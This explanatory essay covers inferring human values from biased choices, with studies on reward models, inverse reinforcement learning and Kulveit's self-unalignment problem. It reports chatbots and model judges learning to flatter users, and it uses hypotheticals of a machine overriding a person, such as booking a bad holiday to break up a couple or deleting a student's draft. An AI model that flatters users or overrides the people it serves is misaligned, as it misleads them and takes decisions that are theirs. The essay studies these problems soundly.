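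On most questions, then, the reward models scored truthful replies higher. The researchers had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies produced more flattery on questions where agreeing with the user scored higher, and less where correcting the user did. So training on the same ratings can make a chatbot honest about one question and flattering about another.

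A reply that agrees with the user can win most of its comparisons with corrections and still score below the average correction. Suppose it is compared with ten different corrections. It beats nine of them 60 per cent of the time, but beats the excellent tenth only 1 per cent of the time. Under Bradley and Terry's formula, each 60 per cent means a lead of 0.41 points, and the 1 per cent means a deficit of 4.6. The nine leads add up to about 3.6, which is less than the deficit, so the reply scores slightly below the average correction.

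Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might reward agreement. Some raters share the user's misconception. This is clearly a mistake, and a company could avoid it by using better-informed raters. Others may like a reply because it is supportive and saves the user embarrassment, and it is harder to say whether this is a bias. A rater who prefers the gentler of two replies to a frightened patient may simply value gentleness, and her choice does not show whether she would still prefer that reply if she knew it was false.

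The same difficulty affects less emotional habits. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where people compare chatbots' answers. The paper lists several known influences on these comparisons, including an answer's length, formatting and opening words, and notes that many of them reflect how people judge rather than errors in recording their judgements.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate flattery, because a comparison doesn't show whether the rater chose the better answer or the more agreeable one. That is true of more comparisons of the same kind, but a company can also ask raters a different question, such as which answer contains a false statement, and check their replies against an encyclopaedia.

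Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that, of all the ways to stop training from increasing flattery, this one changes the result of training the least. They did not test the penalty, though an earlier team had reduced flattery with a similar one. A company using the penalty would still need to know which beliefs are false. That is easy for quiz questions, but there is no answer key for whether modern art is lazy or whether a user should leave her job.

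### Correcting a reward model

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to remove several biases from reward models. They rewrote answers to be longer, more technical, vaguer, more flattering or more list-like, changing as little else as they could. Using 100 pairs for each feature, they checked whether the reward models chose the same version as the majority of three people. Across the reward models and three language models tested as judges, the model's choice conflicted with the majority's in 39.4 per cent of cases.

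Reward models' choices differed least from people's on lists, which people also like. In the data used to train these models, when only one of two answers had a list, raters chose it 65.5 per cent of the time. They chose the answer with technical jargon slightly more often than not, 54.4 per cent of the time, but the reward models came to rely on jargon heavily, and their choices conflicted with the majority's on more than half of the jargon pairs.

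The researchers then added training examples in which the longer, vaguer or more flattering answer was labelled as the rejected one. Average conflict with the majority fell to 32.5 per cent, mostly because the reward models relied less on vagueness and jargon. For flattery, however, conflict rose from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent. The reward models had already chosen flattering answers less often than people did, so training them against flattery took them further from the majority.

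Whether this change was an improvement depends on the standard we use. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the majority's choices, so a reward model that favoured flattery less than people do would count as less accurate. Someone who regards people's taste for flattery as a bias would draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures. Choosing between these conclusions requires a view about what people should want from a chatbot, which the ratings don't provide.

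Companies also use language models in place of human raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which chose the flattering version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for people. These models are no longer current, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model will be free of the biases in the human judgements it replaces.

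### Inferring values from biased choices

An older line of research starts from people's choices rather than their ratings, and tries to describe their biases explicitly. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) wrote a program that simultaneously estimates a person's preferences, false beliefs and impatience from their walk to lunch.

Suppose Alice values lunch at a vegetarian café at 10 and a doughnut at 6, but divides each value by one plus the number of steps to reach it. At the start, the doughnut shop is three steps away and the café is five. The doughnut is worth 6/4 = 1.5 to her and the café 10/6, or about 1.7, so she sets off for the café. When she reaches the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and the café, still two steps away, is worth only about 3.3, so she goes in. Beth has the same tastes but knows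 that this would happen, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

In one test, the program was given three walks in which someone chose doughnuts twice and took the longer route to the café once. It calculated a 59 per cent probability that the person preferred the café. A program that allowed only for random slips produced the opposite result, a preference for doughnuts. When Evans and colleagues showed the same walks to 50 people, 54 per cent said that the walker preferred the café, with a margin of error of seven points. The human judges may therefore have been evenly divided, but many of them clearly did not go only by which food the walker chose more often.

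The program could reach this answer only because Evans and colleagues had defined a preference as what someone would value if waiting made no difference. A person who thinks that enjoying a doughnut now is part of what Alice values would reject that definition, and observing more of her walks would not change their mind.

Evans and colleagues also had to specify which biases the program should look for. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to have a neural network learn the biases from data instead. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who mistook this planning fallacy for impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night. A machine acting on this conclusion might delete the draft so that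 the student could write it again.

Their experiment used simulated walkers on a grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Some walkers planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, impatient, overconfident or too cautious. Each kind also had a version that made random mistakes. The researchers inferred the walkers' values under different assumptions, then calculated how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued those inferred values.

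| What the researchers assumed about the walker | Share of possible reward, per cent |
|---|---|
| Always chooses the best action | 67.0 |
| Chooses the best action apart from random slips | 79.7 |
| Has the same habits everywhere, and 7,000 of the 8,000 examples come with the true values | 89.5 |
| Has the same habits everywhere, and is close to perfect | 86.4 |
| Has the same habits everywhere, and nothing more | 2.6 |

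The network in the last row recovered almost nothing of what the walkers wanted, but it predicted their moves best. On new grids it correctly predicted 72 per cent of the perfect planners' moves, compared with 64 per cent for the network that started by assuming near-perfect choice. This is a practical example of Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result.

The two successful networks relied on something besides behaviour, either a list of true values or the assumption that walkers are nearly rational. Shah and colleagues were cautious even about these successes, because neural networks plan only approximately, and this inaccuracy reduced the reward by more than learning the biases increased it. When the researchers used an exact planner on walkers who really were perfect, they recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward, compared with about 87 per cent for the networks.

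### When a bias reveals more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked how much an observer could learn from biased behaviour if it knew exactly what the bias was. In their simulations, for every bias except one modelled on prospect theory, the observer learned more from biased behaviour than from perfectly rational behaviour, at least at some strengths of the bias. They had expected rational people to be the easiest to understand.

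One simulation involved a driver behind a slower car. The driver had one of four possible sets of values, which differed in how much speed mattered, and an observer tried to infer which set from the driver's behaviour. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way whatever their values, so after watching one of them, the observer still gave the true set a probability of about one in four. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged behind the other car. After watching one of these drivers, the observer typically gave the true set a probability of about one half.

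A bias can therefore be useful evidence. We can infer from Alice's detour into the doughnut shop that she likes the café enough to set out for it but not enough to resist the doughnut. However, an observer who uses the wrong model of her will misread the evidence. When Chan and colleagues treated biased choosers as people who only make random mistakes, the inferred values were sometimes worse than the observer's guesses before seeing any behaviour. Knowing the kind of bias, even without its exact strength, was often enough to avoid this.

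### How wrong the model can be

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2022) studied mathematically how accurately an observer must model a person's choices to infer their values. They proved that an observer who assumes perfect choice has no guarantee of finding the right values if that assumption is wrong in any way. Assuming that the person makes random mistakes is safer, because the observer will still work out which course of action is best for the person as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other.

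The woman at the office may not meet this condition. If her bad estimates lead her to stay late on four evenings out of five, she takes the worse action most of the time. An observer who treated the fifth evening as a random slip would use Bradley and Terry's formula to score staying late about 1.4 points above leaving on time, and would conclude that she likes staying late.

Skalse and Abate also considered errors in the discount rate, which is how much less a reward is worth to someone for each day of waiting. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that even the smallest error in this rate can leave the inferred values almost unrelated to the true ones. In 2022 they had supposed that a small error would do little harm.

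Suppose a man values tomorrow's money at 0.9 times today's. Someone offers him $900 to enter a room, but he must pay $1,000 when he leaves the next day. That payment is worth $900 to him now, so the offer does not affect whether he goes in. An observer who believes that his discount factor is 0.9 therefore cannot tell from his movements whether his values include something like this offer, with a large gain on arrival and a larger loss on leaving.

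If the man's factor is really 0.91, the later payment is worth $910 to him now, and the offer as a whole costs him $10. That could be enough to keep him out of a room he would otherwise have enjoyed. Two sets of values that the observer cannot tell apart would then lead the man to behave differently. A smaller error in the factor would have the same effect if the sums were larger. Real estimates of people's discount rates vary far more than this.

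Other mistakes are harmless. If an observer correctly assumes random slips but misjudges how often they happen, the inferred values still rank every course of action correctly. The result about discount rates also doesn't mean that small errors always cause disaster, because it allows for any values, including extremely large gains and losses that cancel out. Chan and colleagues considered only a few dozen possible sets of values in each of their simple simulations, and rough models often worked there. An observer can similarly exclude strange values from the start, but then has to be right about which values are strange.

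### Three ways to respond

One response to these problems is to model people's biases better and remove them. This suits the planning fallacy, because the bias is well known and can be confirmed by timing the task. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects that any list of known biases may leave out important ones, while a machine that learns biases from data needs some limit on what may count as an error. It suggests assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, as resource-rational analysis does. This is more realistic than assuming perfect choice, but it is still an assumption about which choices are errors.

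Other researchers build human ways of evaluating into training itself. Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation, which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, draws on prospect theory. Raters mark single answers as good or bad, and these marks are much easier to collect than comparisons between two answers. The method scores an answer by how far it is above or below a reference point, with further gains adding less and less. Developers can give bad answers more weight than good ones.

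The method may train good chatbots, but it does not settle which human tendencies a machine should copy when it acts for someone. In Chan and colleagues' version of prospect theory, a gain of x has value log(1 + x) and a loss of x has value −c × log(1 + x), where c measures how much more losses count. Suppose a woman with c = 2 can take a bet with an even chance of winning $10 or losing $5. She would gain $2.50 on average, but the bet's value under this formula is 0.5 × 2.40 − 0.5 × 2 × 1.79, or about −0.6, so she turns it down. A machine that copied her evaluation would turn down every such bet on her behalf. This would serve her well if she values never having to feel small losses, but it would repeat her mistake if she regards her fear of them as a weakness.

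In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the aim that these two approaches share. They argue that preferences are a poor target because people construct them from deeper reasons and values, and because preferences change with time and context. For narrow tasks, where people are willing to trade one value against another, they would still have AI systems learn from preferences. Otherwise, they think an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards.

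This would help reduce flattery. If people agree that a good assistant corrects false beliefs, a chatbot should correct raters' false beliefs even when they enjoy being told they are right. Similarly, an assistant that plans the woman's afternoons could be expected to give her honest estimates of how long tasks take and let her decide how much bedtime matters.

Critics can reply that the biases will come back when people write the standards or judge whether a chatbot has met them. Raters may well think that a confident answer is more honest. But honesty is easier to check than preference, because somebody can find out whether the answer was true. The proposal is less helpful where people disagree about the standard itself. One reader on LessWrong suggested a much simpler standard, that machines should do as they are told and cause no damage. Another replied that people disagree about what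 counts as damage, and gave the example of cosmetic surgery, which some call harm and others an improvement.

### People in conflict with themselves

Even a machine with a perfect model of someone's biases may not find a single set of wishes to serve. Jan Kulveit argues in *The self-unalignment problem* that most plans for making AI do what people want neglect the conflicts inside each person. He imagines a person as parts that want different things but share one picture of the world, and a process that turns the parts' wishes into action. "What the person wants" could then mean either what the process produces or what the parts want.

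A machine that served only the values the process produces could harm a person by changing him. Suppose someone asks for help to be more productive at work. The machine could grant the request by making him care less about his friends, family and sport, leaving more of his attention for work.

If the machine served the parts instead, it might override the person's decision. In another of Kulveit's examples, a woman asks for help choosing a holiday with her partner. The machine works out that after years of thought she would decide to leave him, so it books somewhere horrible to start a quarrel. She may have doubts about him, but she had weighed them against everything else and asked for a holiday.

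A machine could also learn to represent the whole person, including their internal conflicts, and then give every part more power to think. Kulveit worries that the parts would not grow evenly. A wish for more money is easier to calculate with than a wish to be a good friend, so it might come to dominate regardless of how much the person cares about each. He thinks coherent extrapolated volition aims at the right problem but is far from anything an engineer could build.

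Kulveit also discusses a theorem by Andrew Critch about a machine that serves several parties with different beliefs. If the machine makes the most of what they all want, it will tend over time to favour whichever party predicts events best. Suppose the part of the woman that wants to be home for bedtime always expects the work to be quick, while the part that loves the work knows how long it takes. The machine would gradually favour the part that loves the work, and so give her daughter less weight because of her planning fallacy. Kulveit calls the result somewhat cruel.

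### How much an observer can find out

Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly because nobody can properly check these methods on real ones. To check a guess about a real person's values, the experimenters would need to know those values, which they could learn only by making assumptions about the person's biases. In a simulation, the programmer sets the values. A simulation can therefore test whether a method recovers values of a certain form, but not whether people have values of that form.

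Step 3 is therefore much weaker for an outside observer than for the person herself. Unless some fact shows that a choice was a mistake, or the person disowns the choice, the observer has to bring in a standard from elsewhere, as Evans and colleagues did when they decided that Alice's impatience was not part of her preferences.

An assistant with access to the woman's calendar could find that her estimates are 40 minutes too low on average. To be useful, it only needs to assume that she wants them to be right. Over a year it might also find that she stays late on 60 per cent of the evenings when she has a client's message open, and on 20 per cent of the others. The message evidently makes a difference, but the assistant would have to ask her whether it distracts her or reminds her of something she cares about. If she says that it distracts her, the assistant can hide her messages after half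 past five. If she doesn't know, another year of records would make the percentages more exact but wouldn't answer the question.
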